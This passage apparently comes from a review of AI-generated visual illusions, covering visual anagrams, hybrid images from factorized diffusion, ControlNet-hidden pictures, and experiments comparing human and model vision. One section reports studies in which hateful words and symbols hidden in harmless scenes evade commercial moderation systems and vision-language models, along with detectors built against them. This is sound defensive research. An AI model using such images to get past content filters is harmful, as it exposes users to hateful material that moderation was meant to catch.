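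Burgert and colleagues' approach is slower but has fewer requirements. An arrangement has to give the same result each time, be physically possible, and be differentiable, so that a correction to what the viewer sees can be translated into a change to the picture or object being made. Reflection in a curved mirror can meet these conditions, and so can a rendering of a three-dimensional object, as long as the software can calculate how each part of the surface affects the image. Later projects, including Illusion3D, LookingGlass, JanusMesh and Mirror Illusion Art, have extended the idea to mirrors and solid objects.

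Designers had already made such objects without diffusion models. Burgert and colleagues mention a 2018 method for bending a single wire so that it forms a different line drawing from each of several directions, and a 2023 method for printing bumpy surfaces whose colours form different images from different angles. Solid objects also allow an easy solution that a flat sheet doesn't, such as painting a duck on the front of a box and a rabbit on the back. A three-dimensional version is only impressive if the two pictures have to share much of the same surface, so a fair score would need to measure both how much they share and how recognizable each picture is.

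### What viewers could be wrong about

*Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* defines visual illusions as cases where perception deviates from physical reality. Visual anagrams don't fit this definition well, because each reading is correct for the position in which the viewer sees the drawing.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their method can be seen as using generative models to make adversarial examples against humans. The comparison is loose, since an adversarial example has to produce a wrong answer. Most anagrams also aren't ambiguous in the way Rubin's vase is, because a good one has a single clear reading in each position. By contrast, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses 300 generated pictures that mix duck and rabbit in different proportions and are shown without being turned.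 Participants saw each picture for half a second and chose either "duck" or "rabbit".

A viewer can still be mistaken about an anagram. Someone who sees only the upright picture will probably assume that it has one subject, and someone who sees both positions without being told may take them for two different pictures. Hidden overlays are a stronger example. In one, each of four transparent sheets shows an everyday playground, and together they form a QR code. A person holding one sheet sees the playground correctly but has no idea that the sheet carries part of a code. These are false beliefs about what else an image contains, and they reflect how well the image conceals something more than any error in seeing. Geng and colleagues print a set of pictures and invite readers to guess what each shows when flipped. Counting how many people guess right would be a simple test of concealment.

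The method doesn't need an explicit model of human vision, because it aims for two correct readings. ODOG predicts how bright a patch will look, and Chandra and colleagues' programs infer the scene a viewer will believe they are seeing. A diffusion model has instead learned what pictures with a given caption usually look like, from people's photographs and drawings, mostly with captions written by people. If a view resembles other pictures captioned "rabbit", viewers will probably call it a rabbit.

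This also helps to explain why the pictures work on people so readily. A search for an adversarial example looks for images on which the surrogate model is wrong, so there is little reason to expect people's perception to match its output. An anagram search tries to stay among images that are typical of their captions according to the diffusion model, where the model is most reliable. Even this kind of search can settle on patterns that work only on a screen, as happened with the hidden overlays made from raw pixels.

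A person usually does the final check, looking through the output and keeping the good pictures. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) automates this step. It generates 100 candidates for a duck's head that becomes a rabbit's head, and a language model that accepts images names the animal in each position five times. This makes the sorting repeatable, but it replaces the human viewer with another model.

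### The same pixels as a duck and an aeroplane

Psychologists use anagrams to study whether people respond to what an object is or merely to its shape and texture. These are hard to separate in ordinary pictures because animals tend to have more curves than furniture does. An anagram shows an animal and a piece of furniture with exactly the same pixels, which is useful here only if both readings are correct.

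Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used Geng and colleagues' method to study whether vision distinguishes living from lifeless things. They generated several thousand pictures, combining every animal on one list with every object on another, then looked for images that people could identify in both positions. They ended up with six: dog and boot, duck and aeroplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, horse and boat. This gives an idea of how much selection lies behind such a set, though it isn't a success rate, since many of the combinations may have been impossible.

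In the memory experiments, participants saw five pictures for a second. Three seconds later the pictures reappeared with one replaced, and participants had to identify the new one. They were more accurate when the change crossed between living and lifeless things, such as from a rabbit to a boot, than when it didn't, such as from a rabbit to a dog. The difference was 3.7 percentage points in one experiment and 4.7 in a repeat, with 28 people in each. The dog and the boot are the same image in different orientations, so the advantage can't come from any other difference in their pixels.

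The other experiments measured how quickly people found a picture among several others. People found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, 76 to 124 milliseconds faster than a picture among others of its own kind. The effect was about as large when participants hadn't first practised matching the pictures to their names. This is also indirect evidence that people recognize the selected anagrams without being told what to look for.

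However, rotation can change the shape people see. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a square turned by 45 degrees becomes a diamond. To test whether this explained the advantage, Boger and Firestone replaced each picture with a filled outline that kept its overall proportions and orientation but not its details. Among 145 people, the advantage was 76 milliseconds with the anagrams and only 2 milliseconds with the outlines. Another 30 people searched among written words such as "dog" and "boot" and also showed no advantage, so the names alone don't account for the effect.

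The outlines control well for overall shape but not for what lies inside it. They were convex, like a rubber band stretched around the picture, so they left out the gaps between legs and every internal line. If the six animals have more upright strokes than the six objects, participants could use that difference with the anagrams but not with the outlines. Turning the whole display upside down would be a further check, because it would keep every relation between the pictures but make the objects harder to recognize. An effect that depends on recognition should then shrink. With only six images, one or two unusual ones could also influence the result, however many people take part.

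In its assessment of the first version of Boger and Firestone's paper, from June 2026, *eLife* called the evidence solid but asked them to temper the claim that vision represents animacy independently of visual features. The revised version in August has eight experiments instead of seven, and *eLife* now calls the evidence convincing. Boger and Firestone concede that their pictures also divide into natural and man-made things, so the effect might reflect that distinction rather than animacy. Pictures of rocks or trees, which are natural but not alive in the way animals are, could separate the two explanations.

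An earlier study by the same laboratory concerned real-world size. *Controlling for everything*, a conference abstract on the work, gives the example that people know a building is larger than a rubber duck even when both take up the same space on a screen. *A Familiar-Size Stroop Effect* (Konkle and Oliva, 2012) had shown that people pick the larger of two pictures on a screen faster when it also shows the object that is larger in real life. Boger and Firestone reported the same effect in 2025 with anagrams that show a large object in one orientation and a small one in another. Participants also preferred to see each image at a size that suited the real object, according to a Johns Hopkins news release by Rosen.

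Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, noticed that the small objects in these anagrams had a lower centre of mass than the large ones, because turning the picture moved its heavier part up or down. Davis made new images with similar overall shapes that were harder to recognize, and still found the effect, though it was smaller. Part of the original result therefore probably came from the position of the picture's bulk, while the rest may still reflect recognition. Anagrams remain useful, but experiments with them need to control for differences that turning the picture introduces, even though the pixels are the same.

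Anagrams made of loose patches avoid the problem of turning, since the pieces only change places. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, adapted the averaging method to make 72 pairs of animal pictures, each cut into 16 squares that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A viewer who judges by fur or skin alone has nothing to go on, because both animals have the same patches. The score is the share of pairs in which both animals get the right name:

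$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then picked one of nine animal icons. Guessing would get both animals right $1/81$ of the time, or about 1.2%. The paper shows people's score only as a line on a chart, with the best of 86 networks close to it. Two networks trained to match images with text reached 78%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 got 17%. Networks limited to small neighbourhoods of an image scored between 1% and 6%, so the seams between patches don't reveal the animals.

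Doshi and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks. Stronger adversarial training made networks rely more on shape when shape and texture conflicted, but it didn't improve their scores on the anagrams. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to change which animal most people reported. So a network can find changes that people respond to and still fail to recognize an animal from the arrangement of its parts, which people can do in under a second.

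## Hidden pictures that appear at a distance or when blurred

Diffusion models can also produce pictures whose subject changes with viewing distance. Creative Bloq's *These bizarre AI optical illusions made me do a double take* describes one that looks like Marilyn Monroe as a tiny thumbnail and like houseplants up close. The two subjects fill the same space in the same orientation. Broad patches of light and dark form the face, and the fine detail forms the plants.

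### Coarse and fine detail

Blurring a picture leaves its coarse part, and subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the fine part. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a crude blur replaces each pair with its average. The coarse part is 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, a step from light to dark. The fine part is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, a regular alternation. Adding the two parts gives back the original.

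Distance acts like a blur because everything in the picture covers a smaller angle at the eye as the viewer moves away. From half a metre, a dot 1 millimetre wide covers about seven sixtieths of a degree. From four metres it covers less than one sixtieth, which is roughly the limit of normal eyesight, so neighbouring dots merge into grey. A letter 10 centimetres tall still covers 1.4 degrees at that distance and is easy to read. Squinting at the picture or shrinking it has much the same effect.

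Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns used this in 2006 to make hybrid images. They added the coarse part of one photograph to the fine part of another, so viewers see one subject from nearby and the other from far away. Someone has to find two photographs that fit together and line them up by hand.

### One prompt for each scale

Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, generate both parts together. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise in the half-finished image twice, once with the prompt for the distant subject and once with the prompt for the near one. The program keeps the coarse part of one estimate and the fine part of the other, and adds them:

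$$\tilde\epsilon = G_\sigma(\epsilon_{\text{far}}) + \big[\epsilon_{\text{near}} - G_\sigma(\epsilon_{\text{near}})\big]$$

Here $G_\sigma$ is a blur of width $\sigma$. With the crude blur from the example above, suppose the far prompt gives estimates of 0.5 and 0.3 for two neighbouring pixels, and the near prompt gives 0.1 and −0.5. The far estimates average 0.4. The near estimates average −0.2 and differ from that average by 0.3 and −0.3. Adding these differences to 0.4 gives combined estimates of 0.7 and 0.1.

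This keeps the two subjects apart because a denoising step is a weighted sum of the current image $x_t$ and the noise estimate, and blurring a sum is the same as summing the blurred parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \omega_t x_t + \gamma_t \tilde\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_\sigma(x_{t-1}) = \omega_t\, G_\sigma(x_t) + \gamma_t\, G_\sigma(\tilde\epsilon)$$

The coarse part of the new image depends only on the coarse parts of the old image and the estimate, which come mainly from the far prompt. The crude blur would separate the two subjects perfectly, but a real blur fades out gradually as detail gets finer. When the blur passes detail of a certain size at half strength, each prompt supplies half of the estimate for it, so detail of that size still has to fit both subjects.

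The model gets the whole half-finished image for both estimates, so when it works on the plants, it can place leaves and shadows where the face has to be light or dark. This isn't possible when combining two photographs that were taken separately.

The method behind visual anagrams, which averages noise estimates across rotations and rearrangements, fails here because it would give the model a blurred copy of the image, and blurring changes the noise. When Geng and colleagues tried it, it never settled on a picture. They also tried Burgert and colleagues' slower search, which produced the coarse subject but none of the fine one. *Factorized Diffusion* avoids the problem because it leaves the model's input unchanged and changes only the estimate.

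The blur width controls the balance between the subjects. With a narrower blur, the far prompt controls more of the detail, so its subject is more prominent. Geng and colleagues mostly used widths of 1 to 3 pixels for an image 64 pixels across, and scaled them up when the model enlarged the image.

Other ways of splitting an image produce other effects. A picture split into three bands of detail can show three subjects, though Geng and colleagues had to choose the prompts and widths by hand. By separating brightness from colour, they made a picture of a rabbit that becomes a volcano in greyscale, where the ears become plumes of lava. Such a picture should also change in dim light, when people see little colour. Using a blur along one diagonal, they made pictures that change subject when moved quickly in that direction.

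The program can also take one part from an existing photograph and generate the rest. For the T-shirt of the 2024 CVPR conference, Geng and colleagues pasted the letters "CVPR" over a photograph of Seattle, kept the coarse part of the combined image, and generated the fine part as a watercolour of the skyline. They then repaired a few flaws with Photoshop. They wanted people to see only the skyline when they received their shirts, then notice the letters on other people's shirts across the hall.

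### A comparison with the hybrids of 2006

To test their hybrids, Geng and colleagues took eight of Oliva, Torralba and Schyns's images and made new versions with the same subjects. Seventy-seven people recruited online compared each pair, choosing which image showed each of the two subjects more clearly and which was of higher quality. When asking about the coarse subject, the experimenters shrank the images to make it easier to see. Participants consistently preferred the new versions on all three questions. On one question, the majorities ranged from 74% to 93.5% across the eight pairs.

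The diffusion model clearly makes better-looking hybrids, but the test doesn't show how well they work as hidden pictures. Participants knew what to look for, and none of the questions penalized an image if the subject meant to be seen from a distance was also visible up close. In a better test, people would say what they see from one metre and from five, without being told the subjects.

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, gave less clear results. It scored the new versions higher on average, but in four of the eight pairs it scored the older image higher for the coarse subject. To get these scores, Geng and colleagues had to shrink each image by 20 different factors and keep the best result.

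They describe most random samples as passable, with some "catastrophic failures" and a few very good illusions. Sometimes one subject dominates the picture. Flexible subjects such as houseplants and canyons succeed more often, presumably because leaves and rocks can be almost any shape.

### Making a scene follow a template

Most of the hidden pictures in later tests come from a different method, which adds a second network to the diffusion model. ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, takes a template image as well as the prompt. During training, it learns to steer the diffusion model towards pictures that match a given template, such as a sketch of the edges. In simplified form, it changes the diffusion model's internal features $h$ at each step to

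$$h' = h + w\,g(x_t, c)$$

where $g$ is the control network's output for the half-finished image $x_t$ and the template $c$, and $w$ is a weight that the user sets. The prompt still determines what the scene contains, while the template determines where parts of it go.

In July 2023 the group Monster Labs released a control network tuned for QR codes. A scanner only has to distinguish a code's light squares from its dark ones, so roofs, leaves or snow can form the squares if their brightness is right. That September a pseudonymous artist, Ugleh, gave the network a spiral instead of a code and posted the result on Reddit as "Spiral town". The network also works with any other black-and-white shape, including letters. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known picture of people on a city street at night whose clothes spell "OBEY" from a distance.

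Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used the same QR-tuned network for a set of test pictures and chose weights between 1.2 and 1.4. At lower weights people couldn't make out the hidden content, and at higher weights the scene looked unnatural.

This method needs a specially trained network, and the QR version accepts only black-and-white templates, but it works with Stable Diffusion, which stores pictures as compressed codes. *Factorized Diffusion* needs a model that works on pixels, because blurring the codes isn't the same as blurring the picture. When Geng and colleagues tried it with Stable Diffusion, the subjects were recognizable but the images had obvious flaws.

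### Transferring the layout of a photograph

*PTDiffusion* (Gao, Yang and Liu, 2025) hides an ordinary photograph in a scene without training another network. It uses the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns of soft light and dark stripes. A wave's magnitude is the strength of its stripes, and its phase is their position. Changing the phases moves the edges in the picture, so phase determines most of the layout.

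The program first turns the photograph into noise with DDIM inversion, the procedure that *The Art of Deception* applied to brightness illusions. It then runs two denoising processes side by side. One rebuilds the photograph from its noise, and the other generates the scene from random noise and a prompt. After each early step, the program gives the scene the phases of the photograph but keeps the scene's own magnitudes. If $\hat P$ and $\tilde P$ are the phases of the photograph and the scene, and $\tilde M$ is the scene's magnitudes, the new state of the scene is

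$$\tilde z = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\tilde M\, e^{iP}\big), \qquad P = b\,\hat P + (1-b)\,\tilde P$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a grid of codes. The blending weight $b$ is 1 for the first 40 of the 100 steps and falls to zero over the next 20. In the last 40 steps the model works freely on the scene, which smooths over places where the photograph shows too clearly. To make the hidden photograph more or less visible, a user can take the phases from a later or earlier stage of its reconstruction.

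The blending formula has a small flaw because it treats phases as ordinary numbers, although they are angles. The angles 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but the formula gives their midpoint as 0° instead of 180°. This can matter only during the 20 steps in which $b$ is falling.

Sixteen people rated the pictures from 1 to 10 for how naturally the photograph blended into the scene and how well the two balanced. *PTDiffusion* beat six other methods by a large margin, but nobody tested whether viewers could recognize the hidden photograph without having seen it. The comparison also used ControlNet with depth maps instead of the QR-tuned version that artists had adopted. One of the automatic scores is higher when a picture differs more from the hidden photograph, so a scene with nothing hidden in it would score well.

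### Eleven models and 112 pictures

Li and colleagues made their pictures to test vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Half of the 112 pictures hide a word, in Latin letters or another script such as Chinese, and half hide an object such as a face or an animal. They showed the pictures to 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked what each picture contained and whether it hid anything.

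Eight of the models scored zero. The best result was 3 of the 56 objects, by Grok 3. Li and colleagues then named the hidden content and asked whether it was there, so "yes" was always the right answer. Even then, no model got more than 6 of 56 right in either category. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help.

Shrinking the pictures first greatly improved the models' scores. At sizes between 32 and 128 pixels, every model identified at least 51 of the 56 words and 51 of the 56 objects. The scores ranged from 91% to 100%, so the figure of more than 99% in the paper's abstract is too high for several models.

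These scores may overstate the models' ability. A model could be given the hint whenever it failed the direct question, and for the shrunken pictures the paper doesn't separate answers given with the hint from those given without it. The test also had no pictures without hidden content, which would have shown whether a model answers yes to every picture. Li and colleagues chose the range of sizes by trying a single picture on five models, and they didn't measure how well people do.

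Shrinking doesn't work for every model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) gave the same pictures to a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. It got 19 of the 112 right at full size, but only 3 when they shrank the longer side to 64 pixels. It scored 98.2% when they instead asked about seven processed versions of each picture and counted the picture as correct if any version led to the right answer.

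### Ten people and six newer models

*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people. Its pictures hide digits, letters, words or Chinese characters, either in realistic scenes made with the QR-tuned network or in textures such as stripes and random dots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Helped" means the model also received three processed copies of the picture.

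| Viewer | Plain characters | Hidden in scenes | Scenes, helped | Hidden in textures | Textures, helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 20.0 | 88.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 69.8 | 28.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 58.6 |
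| Ten people | – | 99.0 | – | 99.5 | – |

The models could read the characters on a plain background, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failure. They were also told that something was there and asked what it was. Asking them to imagine squinting or standing further away barely changed their scores.

A model that answers "there is no hidden word" in these tests is wrong, while a person who steps back reads both the scene and the word correctly. Because the pictures mislead models but not people, they have more in common with ordinary adversarial examples than with the illusions in earlier sections. However, the pictures were made for people, and the models' failure is a by-product that nobody optimized for.

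People did worse at a glance, though. The ten participants had unlimited time, and all of them began to squint or move back from the screen without being told to. When each picture appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%. They missed something in the pictures they got wrong, which is different from misjudging what they did see. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to selection, because Tu and colleagues had already discarded the 5.5% of pictures in which the generator had destroyed the character.

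An older set of pictures, IllusoryVQA, was harder for people. Chen and Soydaner quote human scores of 96.7% for hidden digits, 93.0% for animals and 74.6% for items of clothing, each with ten possible answers. A network they trained for the task scored 96.0%, 97.6% and 85.5%. It did better than people on animals and clothing but slightly worse on digits, although Chen and Soydaner claim it beat people on all three. Networks can evidently learn to find hidden content when they train on similar pictures and choose from a short list.

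All of the models in the table have successors that none of these studies tested. The July 2026 paper by Chen and Soydaner used an older, very small model for its open questions. Newer models may still fail, or their developers may have fixed the problem by adding such pictures to the training data. A model that can run image-editing tools could also shrink a picture itself, though it might not try to. Testing newer models on the 112 pictures, mixed with ordinary ones, would be an easy way to find out whether they still fail.

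### Why smaller pictures are easier for the models

Tu and colleagues' test imitates squinting and stepping back with three processed copies of each picture. To make a copy, the program keeps only the broadest wave patterns, shrinks the picture and places it on a white background. The strongest version keeps waves that repeat up to six times across a 1,000-pixel picture and shrinks the picture to a tenth of its width. The mildest keeps waves that repeat up to 25 times and shrinks the picture to 40% of its width. The model receives all three copies along with the original, because strong processing reveals large characters but wipes out small ones.

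Shrinking and filtering the pictures both help. With both, Qwen3-VL-8B read 77% of the largest hidden characters, compared with 43% without shrinking and 32% without filtering. In unprocessed pictures, large characters were generally the hardest for the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, read 74% of the small characters in textures but only 2% of the large ones, while people read nearly all of both.

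Tu and colleagues attribute this to fine detail, which draws the models' attention away from the character. In CLIP's image network, which many vision-language models build on, almost all of the most active regions lay on the character when the background was plain. That share fell to about 60% in the hidden pictures and rose to 88% after they were processed. Similarly, Qu and colleagues found that CLIP's descriptions of pictures with the same scene were close together, whatever the pictures concealed. They suggest that this comes from CLIP's training on captions, which usually describe the obvious subject of a photograph.

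These measurements fit the failure but don't fully explain it, because attention maps show where a network's activity is, not what it would need to read the character. The size effect suggests that the letter's scale also matters. If a network has learned mostly from letters that take up a small part of an image, a letter as tall as the whole picture, with strokes made of buildings, is unfamiliar even without distracting detail. Shrinking the picture brings the letter back to an ordinary size.

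### Hateful messages in harmless scenes

People can see hidden pictures that models often miss. Qu and colleagues mention a project that uses this difference to tell human visitors to a website from bots, though a bot that shrinks every picture first might get past it. The same difference also helps people post hateful material that automatic filters miss.

To measure that risk, Qu and colleagues generated 1,860 pictures, each meant to hide one of 62 hateful words or symbols. Three team members judged each picture. They saw the message immediately in 1,031 pictures. In another 540 they found it only with help such as blurring or shrinking the picture, and in the remaining 289 it was incomplete or unrecognizable. Unlike ordinary users, the judges knew which messages to expect.

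Six moderation systems, four of them commercial, flagged few of the 1,571 readable pictures. The best caught 21% of those with words and 25% of those with symbols. None of the nine vision-language models tested caught more than about 10% of either. GPT-4o identified all 62 messages as hateful when they weren't hidden, but flagged only about 3% of the pictures that hid them. Qu and colleagues reported the results to the companies concerned.

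A model might detect the hidden message but leave it out of its answer. To test this, the team also made 260 pictures with hidden digits, which there is no reason to leave out. The best of the nine models named fewer than one digit in ten, so the main problem is that the models don't detect the hidden shape.

Blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. The rate for the best moderation system, an open-source classifier, rose from 21% to 82%. But these figures cover only hateful pictures, and a filter that flagged every blurred image would score 100% on them. The gains therefore mean little until someone also measures false alarms on harmless pictures.

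### A detector that compares seven views

Chen and Soydaner mixed the hateful pictures with ones that hide harmless digits to count false alarms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Fixed rules that apply the same filter to every picture reached at most about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

Their own detector makes seven versions of each picture. One is the original and another has stronger contrast. A third keeps mainly the outlines, and a fourth is heavily blurred. The other three separate a foreground shape from its background in different ways. The program makes the same seven versions of every entry in a library of known words, symbols and digits. CLIP turns each version into a list of numbers, and small trained networks convert these into vectors that can be compared. The score for library entry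 $j$ is

$$S_j(x) = \tau \sum_{k=1}^{7} \alpha_k(x)\,\big\langle z_x^{(k)}, z_j^{(k)} \big\rangle$$

where $z_x^{(k)}$ and $z_j^{(k)}$ represent version $k$ of the picture and of the entry. The product in angle brackets is large when they match, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The weights $\alpha_k(x)$ add up to one and depend on the picture, so the detector can rely on the blurred version of one picture and the foreground shape of another. The entry with the highest score is its best guess at the hidden message. A separate network combines the seven versions and decides whether the picture is harmful.

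The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It flagged 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones. A version trained on the original view alone reached 79.5%, and one that gave all seven views equal weight reached 89.1%. The extra views clearly help, but the benefit of choosing weights for each picture is less certain, because it adds about 4 points and the full detector's result varied by about 3 points between runs.

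Qu and colleagues had already trained a version of CLIP that reached 93.8% on their own test, but they don't mention keeping the test messages out of its training. Chen and Soydaner did keep their test messages out of training, which makes their test harder. Their detector can still name only messages that are in its library, and it did worse on entirely new families of symbols. Most of the hateful pictures it missed hid symbols, especially faint ones.

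False alarms would be a greater obstacle for a large website. The detector wrongly flagged 17 harmless pictures, which at the reported rate implies that the test included only about 180 harmless pictures, all with hidden digits. If a site checked a million pictures, 1,000 of which hid a hateful message, the detector would at these rates catch 959 of the hateful pictures and also flag about 94,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged picture in a hundred would be hateful. Ordinary photographs might cause false alarms much less often than pictures with hidden digits, but the test included none. Chen and Soydaner recommend that people check the detector's decisions, and its output makes this easier by showing which symbol to look for and which version of the picture reveals it best.

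## Why success against a model may fail to carry over to people

Chandra and colleagues searched for faces that change expression with the lighting. The search pushed every face towards a high score, but only about a tenth of the results convinced them. No model matches human vision exactly, so a high score can come from a strong effect on people, an error in the model, or both. Searching for the highest score therefore favours model errors as well as real effects.

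### How a search selects for errors

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an image's score $s$ is its real effect on people, $h$, plus an error, $e$. Across the images that a search might try, both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, and they are independent of each other. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_e$. Among images with the same score, the average real effect is

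$$E[h \mid s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The score needs the same correction that the thermometer's owner made to a hot reading. If the effect on people and the model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, an image that scores 4 has an expected effect of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. The model's errors average zero over all images, but the search has picked images where the error happens to be large and positive. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, the expected effect is only 0.4, and about a third of the images with that score would affect people in the wrong direction.

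The less accurate model also gives more extreme scores. Only one image in 430 reaches a score of 4 with the first model, and the same fraction reaches about 9 with the second. Yet the expected effect on people is 2 for the image that scores 4 and 0.9 for the one that scores 9. Comparing scores from different models is therefore a poor way to tell which one produced the stronger illusion.

In this illustration, a harder search still helps a little because the expected effect rises with the score. Gradient search can do worse, partly because tiny errors add up. Suppose a model's score is wrong by 0.01 for each unit of change in a pixel value, in a direction that varies from one value to the next. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about 0.19. A search that follows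 these errors changes every value in the direction that raises the score, so the errors add up to about 75. A team that tested the model only on random changes would think it very accurate.

Real networks are more complicated than this. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, note that such sums over many values are neither necessary nor sufficient to explain adversarial examples. A search also tends to move away from the kind of image used to train or test the model, and nothing keeps the model's errors small on the images it reaches. If those errors grow faster than the real effect, the search can increase them at the expense of the effect, and its later images will score higher but work less well on people.

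One remedy is to average the scores of several surrogate models. With ten models whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, an image with an average score of 4 has an expected effect of 2.1, instead of 0.4 with one model. But if the models share four ninths of their error variance, the expected effect is only 0.7. Elsayed and colleagues had some success with ten networks, but Dujmović and colleagues' test of images that fooled many networks suggests that networks share some errors.

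### Pitting two models against each other

An image that gets an extreme score because of a model's error is useless as an illusion, but it is a good test of the model. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli used this idea in a method called maximum differentiation, which compares two models that predict a single quantity, such as how distorted an image looks. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes the method as holding one model's response fixed while pushing the other's as high and as low as possible, then swapping the models and repeating.

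In a toy version, an image has two pixels, whose values change by $d_1$ and $d_2$. Model A's distortion score is $d_1^2+d_2^2$. Model B's is $(d_1+d_2)^2$, so it ignores changes that cancel out. If both pixels get lighter by 0.1, the score is 0.02 under A and 0.04 under B. If one gets lighter by 0.1 and the other darker by 0.1, the score is still 0.02 under A but zero under B. A viewer then compares the two results. If they look equally distorted, B is wrong, and if one looks clearly worse, A is wrong. The second round holds B's score at 0.04 while A's changes. Pixel changes of 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.02 under A, while changes of 0.5 and −0.3 score 0.34.

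Researchers more often rank such models by how well they fit thousands of separate measurements. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* points out that maximum differentiation reduces the choice to a single visual comparison. This requires far fewer measurements, but a model that does worse on the image where it differs most from its rival could still be more accurate on ordinary images.

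Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, extended the approach to classifiers. They searched for images that one model labels, say, a 7 and another a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 7, the score is

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is a minimum, so it is high only when all four conditions hold. If model A gives 95% to "7" and 2% to "3", while model B gives 80% to "3" and 10% to "7", the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient. Golan and colleagues looked for scores of at least 0.75. Since people can't agree with both models, every such image is evidence against at least one of them.

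Their first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary digits. They rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present in each image, and they could give all ten a zero. This rating method is an advantage over Reznik and colleagues' 2026 study, in which people had to choose between two models' answers.

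When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly meant nothing to people. The model that best predicted people's ratings has a separate network for each digit, which estimates how likely that digit is to have produced the image. When Golan and colleagues searched for images that this model and an ordinary classifier labelled differently, they almost always got a digit that people could read, and people read it as this model did. In a second experiment, with 60 people and seven models that classify small photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid that learns both to label images and which images are likely. The adversarially trained networks came second, but on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the hybrid.

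No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. The model that best predicted ratings in the digit experiment was worse than ordinary classifiers on ordinary digits, and its designers reported that it fails on photographs. Still, the pattern fits the results in earlier sections. Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian programs also infer what could have produced an image, and diffusion models learn which images are likely. With a surrogate of this kind, a search gains less from images that don't resemble anything.

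The method needs many more images as the number of categories grows. Nine models make 36 pairs, and ten digits make 90 ordered pairs of different labels, so a full set has 3,240 images. With 1,000 categories, it would have about 36 million. Golan and colleagues suggest making only a sample of them.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

The searches described so far look for changes that a model responds to too strongly. A model can also fail to respond to differences that people see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with pairs of images that produce nearly the same response inside a network. They called these metamers, a term from colour vision for physically different lights that look identical.

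The program records the responses $f_k(x_0)$ of one stage of the network, $k$, to a photograph $x_0$. It then starts with noise and changes it by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_k(x_0)\rVert}$$

Later stages depend only on this one, so if the two images' responses match closely enough here, they also match closely in later stages, and the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a result only if the responses matched far more closely than those to random pairs of photographs and the network gave both images the same label.

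Researchers tested images made from ten networks on two groups of 22 and 21 people. Each person saw an image followed by a flash of noise, then chose among 16 categories. People easily recognized images made to match a photograph at a network's early stages, which closely resembled the original. For images matched at the latest stages, many of which looked like noise, people's accuracy fell almost to the chance level of about 6%, although the networks recognized these images as well as the originals. The first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a high rank does not guarantee that a network ignores the same differences between images that people do.

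Adversarial training made the images more recognizable, but not fully recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers (correlation 0.31), so the most robust network available isn't necessarily the best surrogate. Feather and colleagues also point out that a model that merely copied its input would pass this recognizability test perfectly while explaining nothing about vision.

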